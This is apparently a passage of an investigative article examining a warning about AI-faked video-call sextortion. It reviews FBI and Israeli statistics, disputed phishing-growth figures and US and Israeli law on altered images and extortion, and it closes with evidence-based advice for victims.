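Criminals with plenty of money do use AI. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes American charges against two Israelis over their alleged part in a network that operated in several countries. Its members posed as company bosses and lawyers, using AI to fake their faces and voices. Prosecutors put the fraud at $129 million, and one suspect allegedly showed off a $200,000 computer. That network tricked employees into transferring company money, which pays far better than blackmailing individuals.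 If Segal's group really had a lot to invest, takings of a few hundred thousand dollars would be a poor return.

### Wealthy men as targets

Segal gave no figures on who had received the calls. The best public data on victims in the United States come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The centre received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion that year. About 64,000 included the victim's age:

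| Age | Reports | Reported losses | Loss per report | Payments of that size in $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1,297,653 | $115 | 2,616 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7,282,686 | $330 | 909 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8,063,178 | $680 | 441 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6,507,936 | $835 | 359 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6,186,794 | $1,204 | 249 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14,894,547 | $2,433 | 123 |

The average loss rises with every age group, and people over 60 lost about 21 times as much per report as people under 20. The older group filed fewer than a tenth of these reports but accounted for a third of the losses. A blackmailer who wanted more money from each victim would therefore have reason to target older people.

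Older people aren't necessarily rich, and the FBI's table doesn't show victims' income or sex. It doesn't distinguish a retiree who lost all his savings from a rich man who lost the same amount. The averages also include people who reported a threat but paid nothing, so those who did pay must have lost more on average than the table suggests. A few very large payments could account for much of the over-60 total.

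Such averages can be unstable, as they are in the wider category of extortion, which includes threats of violence, prosecution or exposure. Among people over 60, the average loss per extortion complaint fell from about $4,280 in 2023 to $1,970 in 2024, then rose to $5,960 in 2025. Complaints fell from 12,618 to 9,111 between 2024 and 2025, while total losses rose from $24.9 million to $54.3 million. The rise in the average loss could mean that extortionists had begun to choose richer victims, but the earlier fall suggests that the average can change sharply without any change in whom they target.

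So the figures support Segal's reasoning about whom a blackmailer should call, but they can't show whom this group called.

### Earnings of hundreds of thousands of dollars

The Jerusalem Post presents the earnings as Segal's theory of what the group would make if it repeated the scam on a large scale. He gave no total for money already paid, and his only example is a man who may have paid nothing.

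The $300,000 is quite a modest sum for this kind of crime. At the average loss for people over 60 who reported sextortion, it would take 123 payments to reach it. At the average for people in their twenties, it would take 909. Prisoners who accused American servicemen of a similar offence took about $1,270 from each, and at that rate the group would need 236 payments. All these counts are probably too high, because the averages include people who paid nothing. If only one in five of the over-60s had paid, those who did would have lost an average of about $12,000, and 25 such payments would be enough.

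If one video call in a hundred led to a payment of $2,433, the group would need about 12,300 calls to reach $300,000. That is a lot for a small team, but a larger one could manage it over a few months. The forecast is therefore believable, but it isn't evidence that anyone has earned the money.

### What the FBI's AI figures include

In 2025 IC3 recorded 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. These totals give little support to a warning about AI blackmail, because investment fraud made up $632 million of the losses. The text of the report's AI chapter covers how criminals use AI in investment scams, romance scams, job fraud and fake business emails, but not in extortion.

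The chapter's tables do include extortion, with 1,764 complaints in the AI category, second only to investment fraud. Those complaints made up 2% of all extortion complaints. The losses were only $2.9 million, or about $1,670 per complaint, and made up about 0.3% of the AI-related losses.

IC3 applies the AI label when a complaint refers to artificial intelligence. The count can therefore include victims who wrongly suspect AI, and may miss those who don't recognise a fake. If the target of Segal's scheme remembered seeing an adult and filed a complaint, he would probably mention AI, so IC3 should label his case. But the published table wouldn't distinguish it from a case in which a blackmailer had altered the victim's own photograph.

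The data also end in December 2025, more than five months before Segal's interview. If the scheme began in 2026, none of these complaints can be about it. The FBI issued more than 30 public warnings in 2025, and the one whose title is closest to this subject is about a different scam, in which criminals alter pictures of a person to support a false kidnapping claim.

### The spread to Israel

Segal predicted that the scheme would soon reach Israelis, but searches of Hebrew and English news have found no confirmed case in Israel or anywhere else from June to early December 2026. He gave no date, so the prediction could still come true. The blackmailers wouldn't need new technology to call Israelis, and they would hardly need Hebrew if they played a video without speaking.

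The closest Israeli case is the November indictment of the Tel Aviv man accused of blackmailing women with AI-made sexual images. The Jerusalem Post reported that prosecutors asked the court to keep him in custody until the case ends. The images were of the women he was allegedly blackmailing, so the case shows that Israelis face AI sextortion, but not that the scam described in the warning has reached Israel.

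A case in Singapore comes closer to Segal's sequence of a call, an alteration and a threat. Cabael (2024), in *Scammers using deepfake nude images to demand money from victims in Singapore*, describes a 21-year-old man who met a woman on a dating app. She insisted on a video call, and hours later she sent him a picture of his face on another man's naked body and demanded $1,000. Unlike the blackmailers Segal described, she faked the victim's own image.

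Israeli statistics don't help much, because the most accessible ones cover cyberattacks in general. The National Cyber Directorate's hotline received 26,500 reports in 2025, up 55% from the year before, according to CTech's *Israel’s cyber front intensifies as attack attempts and alerts soar*. The largest categories were phishing (13,700 reports), attempts at influence and intimidation (3,404), and attempts to break into email and social media accounts (2,931). A report from a man accused of watching a child might be in any of the remaining categories, or he might never have called.

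The Israel Internet Association also runs a helpline. The Jewish Press (2025) reported that 45% of calls in the association's latest annual report were about cyber matters, up from 36%, and that hacked social media accounts made up 27% of all calls. Neither percentage is specific to sextortion.

In the first half of 2025, sextortion was the most common sexual offence against boys reported to Israel's 105 hotline, which handles online harm to minors, and most of those victims were 14 to 17, Livneh writes. This confirms that sextortion is widespread in Israel, but among teenagers rather than the wealthy men Segal had in mind. Police complaints from adults about video calls would be a better test of his prediction.

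### Where the phishing percentages come from

Segal told The Jerusalem Post that phishing attempts had risen 2,500% in two years, which means 26 times as many as before. Ynetnews' *Phishing explodes beyond email as attackers flood every workplace channel* attributes the same figure to Cyvore's data but counts the rise from late 2022, about three and a half years before June 2026. It also reports that credential phishing rose nearly 1,000%.

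Segal had claimed a smaller rise in April 2025. In CTech's *Cyvore emerges from stealth to secure digital workspaces*, he said that malicious messages and credential phishing together had risen more than 1,300% over two years, and that 77% of cybersecurity professionals reported being targets. He put the number of attacks at 34 billion a day. In later articles the number is 15 billion, less than half as many, although the claimed percentage rise is almost twice as large.

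The older figures resemble those of another security company. In October 2023, SlashNext (2023) reported rises of 1,265% in malicious phishing emails and 967% in credential phishing, and said that 77% of the professionals it surveyed had been targets. Both its increases and Cyvore's later 2,500% are counted from the fourth quarter of 2022. Cyvore didn't exist until the summer of 2024, so it can't have measured the 2022 level through its own customers. Cyvore may have borrowed SlashNext's figures and updated them, but no source confirms this, and it could have obtained older data elsewhere.

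Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext didn't disclose how many emails it had analysed. If it examined far more mail at the end of the period than at the start, it would have found more phishing even if criminals had sent no more. A later SlashNext report put the rise in malicious emails since November 2022 at 4,151%, according to BetaNews' *Malicious emails increase over 300 percent*.

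Counts by other organisations look very different. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body, recorded 3.76 million phishing attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026). The total for the 12 months to June 2026 was almost the same, at about 3.79 million. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows a 10% rise on the previous quarter, and one member company found 40% more phishing by text message. But the quarter's total was still about 5% lower than a year earlier.

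APWG counts phishing websites, however, and one site can serve thousands of different links. Email systems also stop some people from forwarding suspicious messages to APWG. The number of messages could therefore have grown much faster than the number of sites.

Phishing complaints to the FBI fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, from 298,878 to 191,561, while reported losses rose by more than 1,000%, from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. Someone could therefore accurately describe phishing as declining or as rising sharply, depending on whether they counted complaints or losses.

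Large increases can also be real for a single technique that was rare to begin with. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw 1,380% more "device-code" phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. This technique gets around ordinary identity checks. Segal's claim covered all phishing, where such growth would be far more surprising.

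In Israel, the Cyber Directorate reported a 35% rise in phishing reports for 2025, but that percentage is uncertain. A year earlier, The Jerusalem Post had reported about 17,000 incidents for 2024, about 7,000 of them (41%) phishing. The 2025 total of 13,700 phishing reports would be nearly double that. The Directorate may have changed its categories between the two reports.

Segal's count of 183 new phishing attempts in one day is easier to believe. The Directorate's hotline averaged about 38 phishing reports a day in 2025, but June 2026 was a busy month. L'Orient Today's *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026, Israeli cyber chief says* reports that Israel registered some 4,800 hostile cyber incidents that month, or about 160 a day. Not all of those incidents were phishing, and Segal may have counted reports to his own company.

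### Cyvore's business and its tool

Segal started Cyvore with brothers Yiftach and Yoav Rotem. It sells software that looks for fraud in workplace email, chat and video meetings. In April 2025 it had ten employees and had raised $2.5 million. By spring 2026 it had raised $4 million, was seeking a larger investment round and preparing to expand its US sales, according to Ynetnews' *From mom's inbox to global clients*. The warning addressed Israelis and Americans, and Cyvore's customers are in those two countries.

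In the June interview, Segal recommended ScanMySMS, a free tool that checks whether a suspicious message, link, screenshot, QR code or phone number belongs to a known phishing campaign. Cyvore also uses anonymised reports from the tool to track new scams. Cyvore's *From Side Project to Strategic Acquisition* describes the tool as an acquisition, although press coverage says Cyvore launched it.

The tool would help only partly against this scam. It might catch a malicious link to a private video session, or a phone number that someone had already reported. It can't examine an upcoming call from a new number, and the later threat may contain no link.

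The National Cyber Directorate has recommended ScanMySMS, which is a point in its favour. But the Directorate is a Cyvore client, so its recommendation isn't entirely independent, and the recommendation concerns phishing rather than blackmail.

Security companies often learn of new scams before the public does, because people bring them suspicious messages. Segal had a commercial reason both to share what he knew and to make a single case sound like the start of a wave of scams.

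### How much silence can explain

Segal's view that most targets would avoid the police has some support. The FBI says shame, fear and confusion often keep sextortion victims from seeking help. Livneh cites a 2025 American survey by the child-protection group Thorn in which fewer than a quarter of victims had told a parent. An adult accused of watching a child has even more to fear than those victims did.

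But some victims do speak up despite the shame. IC3 received more than 19,000 sextortion reports from people aged 40 or over in 2025. More than 800 men told the Massachusetts teacher with the scam website about their blackmailers, even though the blackmailers had accused them of contact with a minor.

The silence is more surprising if the blackmailers have caught many men. Suppose 123 men paid, and each independently had a 2% chance of telling someone who made the story public. The chance that no story would emerge is then 0.98^123, or about 8%. It would be 29% if each man had only a 1% chance, and 82% if only ten men had paid and each had a 2% chance. Men who refused to pay could also speak up, which would make complete silence less likely.

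These percentages are only illustrations. A victim might tell the police without any newspaper hearing of it, or a reporter might describe the case as ordinary sextortion. Still, the lack of a second account fits a small or very new scheme better than a mass operation that had been running for six months.

### Two readings of the warning

One argument for believing Segal is that criminals had already done almost everything he described. The Indian gangs recorded men during calls that lasted a few seconds, and in Delhi they told a man that the woman on the screen was a minor. Face replacement works on recorded video, and in Singapore a blackmailer made a fake picture within hours of a call. A gang would only have to combine these methods. Few victims would want to repeat the resulting accusation to anyone, so on this view we should expect a lack of reports. Segal also said that he was guessing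 about the payments. And if he had invented the threat to promote ScanMySMS, he could have chosen one that the tool was better at stopping.

A sceptic can reply that familiar parts make a story easy to believe whether or not it is true. Anyone who followed the earlier cases could have worked out that this scheme was possible. The interview describes only one victim, without a name, date or location, and the source is the head of a young company that was looking for investors and American customers. His phishing figures are another reason for caution, because the same 2,500% figure appears for two quite different periods. It is also risky to treat the lack of reports from victims as evidence of the scheme, since there would be no reports if it had no victims.

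Sceptics have a stronger case against the network than against the single victim. Segal could well have heard about a real man whose wife was with him, and blackmailers were already capable of such a scam. His claims about a rich Middle Eastern group and a large number of American targets go much further, and he offered no evidence for them that others can check.

Cyvore could publish some evidence without exposing any victim, including how many people had reported such calls, in which months and from which countries, and whether the company had seen an altered clip or only heard about one. If ScanMySMS users have submitted the callers' phone numbers, Cyvore could also show whether the same numbers had reached several men.

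## The law on the threat and on the altered video

Answering a video call and seeing an adult on the screen is not a crime under the American and Israeli laws on child sexual abuse material. If events went as Segal described, the blackmailers are threatening to report their target for something he didn't do. His legal position becomes more complicated when they send him the altered clip, because he then has a file on his phone that appears to show a child.

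### Possession and viewing in the United States

The main federal offence, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), applies to anyone who "knowingly possesses, or knowingly accesses with intent to view" child sexual abuse material. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 20 if the child is prepubescent or under 12. Knowingly receiving the material carries 5 to 20 years.

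In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court read "knowingly" in a closely related offence as applying to the performer's age as well as the sexual content. Prosecutors must therefore prove that a man knew the person on his screen was under 18. This would help an American in the position of the Delhi victim, who had only a caller's word for the woman's age. Answering an unexpected call also does not show intent to view a child.

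The altered clip raises a different question, because the U.S. Code defines the illegal material in three ways:

1. A real minor took part in making it.
2. It is a digital or computer-generated picture that an ordinary person would take for a real minor.
3. Someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to take part.

A convincing clip could meet the second definition even though the woman was an adult. If the blackmailers took the face from a photograph of a real child, it could also meet the third. Prosecutors would have to show that the child was recognisable as an actual person, but they would not have to identify the child.

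The second definition dates from 2003. An earlier law had banned pictures that merely appeared to show a minor. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* explains that the Supreme Court struck down that ban in 2002 as it applied to pictures made without real minors. Congress then limited the ban to near-perfect fakes and gave defendants a defense if they can show that everyone who took part was an adult, or that nobody used a real minor to make the picture. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2003), reporting on an early version of the bill, called this "an absolute affirmative defense".

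"Affirmative" means the defendant has to raise and prove the defence. He must give notice at least 14 days before the trial and describe any expert evidence he plans to use. Segal's saying about proving that you don't have a sister therefore has some basis in American law. Prosecutors could show that the clip looks real and leave the man to prove the woman's age. But he would need this defence only if prosecutors charged him and could prove he knowingly had the clip.

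Lawyers dispute whether the Constitution allows the government to punish someone for having a realistic picture that involved no child at all. The law is also unsettled on clips that show a real child's face. For such pictures, the statute rules out the defence that no real minor was used, but it doesn't expressly rule out the defence that all the performers were adults. Federal appeals courts have upheld convictions for putting a real child's face on an adult's body, but the best-known cases involved men who had made the pictures themselves.

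### A file the target didn't ask for

Once a man has watched the blackmailers' clip, keeping it becomes risky because he knows what it contains. The U.S. Code gives him a defence to a possession charge if he had fewer than three images and, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave it access to them. The defence also requires that he didn't keep a copy or let anyone other than the agency see the images.

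An innocent man could easily break that last condition by showing the clip to his wife, or by sending it to a friend who knows about computers or to a security company. He might then lose the defence. Deleting the clip would satisfy the statute but also destroy evidence of the blackmail, which is a good reason to go to the police instead.

The defence has other gaps. A man who is sent three still pictures is over the limit, and the statute doesn't specify how many images a video counts as. The defence also covers possession but not receipt. These gaps are probably less dangerous than they look, since prosecutors would still have to prove knowledge and would have little reason to charge a man who had brought them the clip and the demand for money.

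Federal law has a separate offence for obscene depictions of minors, which can apply even if the child doesn't exist. *18 USC 1466A* includes a similar defence for people who destroy or report the material. States have their own laws, so a man who has received such a clip would need advice from a lawyer who knows the local rules.

### Possession and viewing in Israel

The maximum sentence is much lower in Israel, where the Penal Law provides for up to one year in prison for possessing an obscene publication that contains the likeness of a minor, or for "consuming" one without possessing it. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, added the ban on consuming in November 2014. Hardoof's *בשם הילד*, a Hebrew law article, describes it as the country's first direct ban on merely viewing something.

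The offence exempts anyone who has or views the material by chance and in good faith, which seems to fit a man who opens a blackmailer's message. Under the Penal Law, a defendant who says he didn't know someone's age has to prove it for several related offences, but not for possession or viewing. A district attorney must also bring the charge or approve it in writing, so a man can't be put on trial on a stranger's accusation alone.

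It is less clear whether the possession offence covers an adult whom software has made to look like a child. The law against publishing such material, which carries up to five years in prison, expressly includes a simulated or drawn minor, while the possession offence mentions only the likeness of a minor. The Knesset enacted both provisions in the same 1998 amendment, which suggests that it left simulation out of the possession offence on purpose. But the publishing offence introduces simulation with the word "including", so a court might decide that "likeness" already covers it. When a criminal law has several reasonable readings that fit its purpose, Israeli courts must choose the one most lenient to the accused, which favours the narrower reading.

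The exemption doesn't specify how long a man may keep a file after he learns what it is, and it has no equivalent of the American rule about destroying or reporting. A separate defence covers possession for a "legitimate purpose", which would presumably include saving the clip for the police. Hardoof criticises that phrase as vague. He would also read "consuming" as buying, so someone who only accessed the material wouldn't have committed the offence.

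Forwarding the clip would weaken a claim of good faith. A Haifa Magistrate's Court decision describes a possession charge against a man who allegedly belonged to a WhatsApp group that circulated such material, kept some of it on his phone and sent it to two other people. He would have much more trouble claiming he had the material by chance than someone who received a single clip from a blackmailer and took it to the police.

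### What the blackmailers have committed

Demanding the money is a crime even if the accusation is true and the victim did watch illegal material. American federal law forbids threatening, across state or national borders, to accuse someone of a crime in order to extort money. A second offence, blackmail, covers demanding payment for not reporting a violation of federal law.

Israel's main offence is extortion by threats. It includes threats to damage a person's good name or to publish something about him, if the aim is to make him act. The two countries' maximum prison terms differ considerably:

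| Conduct | United States (federal) | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Extorting money with a threat to accuse someone of a crime | 2 years | 7 years, or 9 if the victim gives in |
| Presenting or publishing the clip as showing a child | 20 years (minimum 5) | 5 years |
| Publishing a fake sexual image of an adult without consent | 2 years | 5 years, if the law covers fakes |
| Threatening to publish such an image | 18 months | 7 years if the aim is extortion, otherwise 3 |

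In the United States, a conviction over the picture can bring a far longer sentence than one for the threat, while Israeli law treats the threat as the more serious offence. American prosecutors can also charge offenders with fraud, as they did with the South Carolina prisoners. Wire fraud carries a sentence of up to 20 years.

The 20-year maximum in the second row comes from a provision of the U.S. Code that forbids presenting material in a way meant to make another person believe it shows an actual minor in a sexual situation. The provision also covers "purported material", so the picture needn't be what the sender claims. The blackmailers in Segal's scheme could therefore go to prison for calling the woman a child, even though she was an adult. The defence that all the performers were adults could help a blackmailer accused of ordinary distribution, but it doesn't apply here. The Supreme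 Court upheld the provision in *United States v. Williams* (2008).

If they used a real child's face, they could be imprisoned for up to 15 years under another provision for distributing the altered picture, or for making it with intent to distribute it.

Israeli law is less clear. Its publishing offence covers simulated minors, but a court would have to decide whether sending a clip to one man counts as publishing. Hardoof writes that the concept of publishing has already spread into areas lawmakers never imagined. Extortion would be the simpler charge, because it doesn't depend on what the clip shows or who has seen it.

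### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law in the United States in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent. The law also covers "digital forgeries", meaning realistic fakes of an identifiable person. It would clearly apply to a blackmailer who put an American official's face on a naked body and threatened to post the result.

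The Act fits the June 2026 scheme less well. The man's half of the recording is genuine and may show only his face, so it probably isn't an intimate image of him. The forged half shows the woman, or a child whose face the blackmailers used. The blackmailers also threaten to report the man, whereas the Act covers publishing online. Prosecutors would do better with the older extortion laws, unless the blackmailers also threatened to post the clip.

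Victims may eventually be able to sue as well. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Senate unanimously passed a bill in January that would let people sue whoever made an intimate deepfake of them, and sent it to the House. Here too, the woman or the child would have a stronger claim than the man. Federal law on child sexual abuse material already allows "any person aggrieved" by a violation to claim damages, and the man could argue that this includes him. Neither route is much use if nobody has identified the caller.

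### Israeli law on deepfakes

Israel has punished publishing sexual images without consent since 2014, when it amended its sexual harassment law. Supreme Court justice Yosef Elron refused to hear a further appeal in one such case, holding that distributing nude photographs without consent violates the victim's rights to privacy, dignity and a good name (Library of Congress, 2021). The court in *State of Israel v. Ofir Hai Aharon* noted that the legislature had set the punishment at five years (Afik & Co., 2025).

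Lawmakers wrote that offence with real photographs and recordings in mind, so a defendant could argue that it doesn't cover an invented body. Two private members' bills from 2026 would change related law. One, with coalition and opposition sponsors, would require social networks to act against harmful content. The other concerns election advertisements made or substantially altered with AI. Neither is specifically about sexual deepfakes, but two cases from late 2026 show that prosecutors can bring charges under existing law.

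### The Nazareth and Tel Aviv cases

On 15 September 2026 a woman from northern Israel went to the police after a stranger sent her a picture on WhatsApp in which she appeared to be naked. He threatened to spread it unless she paid 50,000 shekels. Investigators had her keep writing to him and let him believe she would pay. According to Ynet, he agreed to meet her that day and changed the location at the last minute. She waited in her car near the village of Shimshit while detectives watched. They moved in before she had handed over any money and caught him as he tried to run.

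The suspect, a 34-year-old from Nazareth, was a convicted sex offender under a supervision order. Prosecutors say he took the woman's photograph from social media and used a computer to make the fake. They charged him with extortion by threats, invasion of privacy and breaching the order. The extortion charge would have been the same if the image had been real.

The Tel Aviv case involved many more women and, in most instances, threats to publish AI-made images. The Jerusalem Post reports that the defendant allegedly took the women's pictures from Facebook and Instagram and used dozens of phone numbers and virtual SIM cards to hide his identity. He is also accused of publishing some of the fakes and setting up WhatsApp profiles in the names of women he had already targeted to approach others. The newspaper doesn't report what he demanded.

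Prosecutors charged him on 26 November with extortion by threats, making threats, sexual harassment, harassment by telephone or other telecommunications, and impersonation with intent to defraud. The sexual harassment charge may mean they think existing law covers AI-made images. But it could also rest on the degrading remarks he allegedly made to the women, so the case may not settle the question.

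Both suspects were in Israel, where the police could arrest them without asking another government. The Nazareth man was also easier to catch because he came to collect the money. A blackmailer who takes cryptocurrency, or has the money sent to someone else's bank account, doesn't need to meet anyone.

### When the caller is abroad

Israel can apply its criminal law to a caller in another country. Its Penal Law treats an offence as domestic if any part of it happens in Israel. The law also covers attempts and conspiracies abroad if the offenders mean to commit the crime at least partly in Israel. Under an older English translation of the Penal Law (1977), a foreign law or court decision doesn't limit this power. American extortion law likewise covers threats that reach the United States from abroad. The difficulty is identifying and catching the caller.

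Companies in several countries may hold the phone, messaging and payment records, and may not keep them for long, so police have to ask quickly for the data to be preserved, then make a formal request to see it. Israel and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which provides for both steps among its members. If the records lead to a suspect, the police where he lives have to arrest him. A court there must then usually approve his extradition, which generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Extortion should meet that test almost anywhere, but some governments won't cooperate at all, as Iran would not with an Israeli request.

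In the executive-impersonation case, for example, the alleged fraud ran from July 2024 to February 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that two suspects were arrested in Spain, one in June and one in August, and the third in Britain in September. Prosecutors in New York announced the charges on 5 November, while all three were awaiting extradition. They face up to 20 years in prison for conspiracy, money laundering and other offences.

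The fraudsters allegedly told employees that the company was working on a confidential deal, then sent them to a fake lawyer. One New York investment firm nearly lost $2.85 million this way. An employee had already authorised the transfer when the operations department stopped it, according to Edelson.

Investigators in that case had advantages they may not have with Segal's blackmailers. The victims were companies with an obvious reason to report their losses, and the money went through bank accounts. The sums were also far larger. The six losses ABC News lists total about $31.9 million, and even the smallest, nearly $2.7 million, was far more than Segal expected his whole group to make. A victim who lost $2,000 would have trouble persuading police in several countries to spend months on his case, unless they could link it to many others.

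Even in large cases, cooperation is slow and often incomplete. Polish police arrested a Ukrainian-Israeli man in 2023 over a fake brokerage scheme, but he didn't reach the United States until September 2024. The Justice Department said he was the first of three defendants to be arrested. Forfeiture proceedings in the country of Georgia returned $2.8 million to the victims, according to a later Justice Department statement. In a Ghanaian case involving romance scams and more than $100 million, three suspects arrived in the United States in August 2025 while a fourth remained at large, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ghanaian Nationals Extradited for Roles in $100M Romance and Wire Fraud Ring*.

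Extradition isn't always necessary, because the police where the blackmailers live can take on the case themselves, as they did in Côte d'Ivoire. This may be more realistic when the blackmailers take a few thousand dollars from each man, since the local police can combine complaints from several countries against the same gang.

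## What to do after a threat, and whether it works

Police can build a large case out of small blackmail payments only if the victims come forward. Official advice is to report the crime and refuse to pay. Reporting is harder for a man who has received a clip like the one Segal described, because the evidence he should keep may be illegal to copy or send.

### The standard advice

In *Dealing with sexual extortion*, Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, advises victims not to send money or more pictures. They should save the evidence, including the threats, the dates and times, the account names, and any phone number or bank account the blackmailer gave. They should report the crime, then block the blackmailer and ask their friends to do the same. Victims can deactivate their social media accounts for a while but shouldn't delete them, because deleting them may erase evidence. Those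 who have already paid should quickly contact their bank or the transfer service, which may be able to stop the payment.

The FBI has long told victims to ignore and block blackmailers. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, adds that victims don't need to negotiate or explain why they won't pay.

A man in the position Segal described should also keep the record of the call, which may show that a stranger called him and how long he stayed on the line. Anyone who was with him should write down what they saw while they still remember it clearly.

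A victim sometimes has a reason to wait before blocking the scammer. In the Nazareth case, the police caught the suspect after having the victim keep writing to him. A victim who can reach the police quickly could ask whether they want the conversation left open, but he shouldn't try to set a trap himself.

Blocking one number may also lead to a call from another by someone claiming to be a police officer. Looking up the number isn't enough to verify the caller, as Jared Johns's case showed. It is safer to hang up and call the police station's published number.

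Both organisations tell victims to confide in someone they trust. This matters even for a man who goes to the police. The 22-year-old in Michigan reported his blackmailer and killed himself the same day. Anyone thinking of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call the emotional support service ERAN on 1201 in Israel.

### Where to report it

Americans can contact their local police, an FBI field office, the FBI's phone line (1-800-CALL-FBI) or its online complaint centre, IC3.gov. If a child is involved, they can also use the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation. A man who suspects the blackmailers used a real child's face should mention it, because the police may be able to find that child.

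In Israel, a victim can file a complaint at a police station or call 100 in an emergency. The National Cyber Directorate's hotline, 119, takes reports of online attacks and scams, but only the police can open a criminal investigation. The 105 hotline takes reports of harm to minors. Men who want to talk to someone before deciding whether to file a complaint can call the rape crisis centres' line for men, 1203.

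FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), an investigation with the Associated Press, notes that most sextortion crimes are never solved. But a man falsely accused of watching a child has a reason to report the threat even if it doesn't lead to an arrest. If the blackmailers later send the clip to the police, the police will already have his account, along with the threat and the demand for money. He would find it much harder to explain why he had paid and kept quiet.

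### Handling the altered clip

Following the usual advice on saving evidence can get a victim of this scam into legal trouble. eSafety recommends screenshots and screen recordings as a quick way to save what a blackmailer has sent, but if the conversation includes the altered clip, a screenshot may copy an image that the law treats as child sexual abuse material.

The National Cybersecurity Alliance warns people not to share sexual images of minors, and to follow instructions from the police or child-protection professionals on preserving them. It doesn't discuss clips that only appear to show a child, but the warning may still apply to a man who receives one, because American law can cover realistic fakes.

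A cautious victim would save the written threats, account details and payment demands without capturing the clip itself, then promptly call the police and ask what to do with the phone. He can describe the clip to his wife, but he shouldn't show it to her to prove that it is fake, or upload it to a deepfake-detection website. If he can't reach the police soon, he needs a lawyer's advice on whether to keep or delete it.

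eSafety also recommends two free services that help stop pictures from spreading. They turn a picture into a digital fingerprint, which participating platforms use to block copies, so the victim doesn't have to send them the picture itself. StopNCII.org is for adults, and NCMEC's Take It Down service is for people who were under 18 in the picture. StopNCII.org might help an official whose face blackmailers had put on a naked body. Neither service suits the man Segal described, because the sexual part of the clip doesn't show him and he would need to keep a copy to make the fingerprint.

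### What happens to people who pay

The Canadian teenager in FRONTLINE's investigation paid $500 and asked whether they were done. "Not just yet," the blackmailer replied. Larger collections of cases suggest that blackmailers often continue after being paid, though estimates of how often vary widely.

The child-protection group Thorn and NCMEC examined reports about minors from sample periods between 2020 and 2023 for Thorn's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024). Only 8.9% of the sextortion reports described any effect on the victim. Of those, 38% mentioned a payment, and 27% of the victims who had paid described further demands. Thorn also cites a 2022 Canadian Centre for Child Protection study of posts on Reddit's sextortion forum, in which 93% of posts about paying mentioned more demands.

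A later analysis of the same forum covered more than 5,000 posts over five years. According to the Knysna-Plett Herald's *Sextortion scams surge worldwide as teenage boys remain primary targets* (2026), which doesn't name the researchers, 26% of the victims had paid, and 55% of those who paid faced further demands.

| Source | Cases | Victims who paid | Payers who faced more demands | Pictures shared |
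|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | Reports about minors, 2020–2023 | 38% of reports that described effects | 27% | 102 of 1,837 reports that named a platform (5.6%) |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | Reddit posts | Not given | 93% | Not given |
| Knysna-Plett Herald | More than 5,000 Reddit posts | 26% | 55% | 1.4% |

The forum figures may be too high, because people facing a second demand have more reason to ask strangers for help than people whose blackmailer took the money and disappeared. Thorn's figure is probably too low, because many of its reports contained only a few sentences and some victims may have written them before the next demand arrived. The true share could lie almost anywhere between the two, but even 27% would mean that paying often fails to end the demands.

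A blackmailer who is paid also learns that the victim has money and is frightened enough to hand it over. In the Delhi case of June 2025, the man first paid 150,000 rupees, out of an eventual total of 1.4 million. If he had stopped there, he would have saved nearly 90% of what he lost. A victim who has already paid once can therefore still gain a lot by refusing the next demand.

The opening price is often negotiable. In Thorn's data, the median demand was $390 and the median payment was $100, which suggests that many blackmailers took whatever they could get. Adults face higher demands. *Online sextortion* (Edwards and Hollely, 2023) found a median demand of $700 in reports that victims sent to the Scam Survivors website over ten years. The site collected 23,705 reports but never asked whether the victims had paid, so the reports can't show whether refusing works.

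Fear seems to make people more likely to pay. In the Reddit analysis, 30.4% of victims who described themselves as emotionally overwhelmed had paid, compared with 12.3% of those who stayed relatively calm. Fear may not explain the whole difference, because worse threats would give people more reason both to panic and to pay. Still, the finding supports the advice to talk to someone before sending money.

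### How often blackmailers carry out their threats

eSafety tells victims that blackmailers "usually give up" when they realise they won't be paid, and move on to someone else. It gives no percentage. The regulator does see many cases, though. eSafety's *How sextortion unfolds* counts more than 3,300 reports of sexual extortion in 2025, 86% of them from males and 42% from males aged 18 to 24. That is about 2,800 reports from males, roughly half of them from young men. The age groups it publishes don't show how many reports came from older, wealthier men like those Segal described.

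Other evidence also suggests that blackmailers don't carry out most threats. Only 1.4% of the victims in the Reddit analysis said that blackmailers had distributed their pictures. Thorn found 1,837 reports that named a platform where the picture would supposedly appear, and 102 of them confirmed that someone had shared it. When blackmailers did share pictures, they often sent them privately to a limited number of people. The anti-scam forum ScamWarners' *Sextortion scam* tells victims that blackmailers "almost never" follow through, citing 3,612 cases, but it doesn't explain how it followed up on them.

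All these figures probably miss some victims. A person may write for help on the day of the threat and never report what happened a week later, or may not know that a colleague has received the picture. Thorn therefore treats its own count as a minimum.

More importantly, none of these studies compares victims who paid with similar victims who refused. Suppose blackmailers exposed 5% of the people who refused and 2% of those who paid. Most people who refused would still escape exposure, but a victim could reasonably think paying reduced his risk. The published percentages can't rule this out. The case for refusing rests on the low overall rate of exposure, the frequency of further demands, and the possibility that a blackmailer will take the money and publish anyway.

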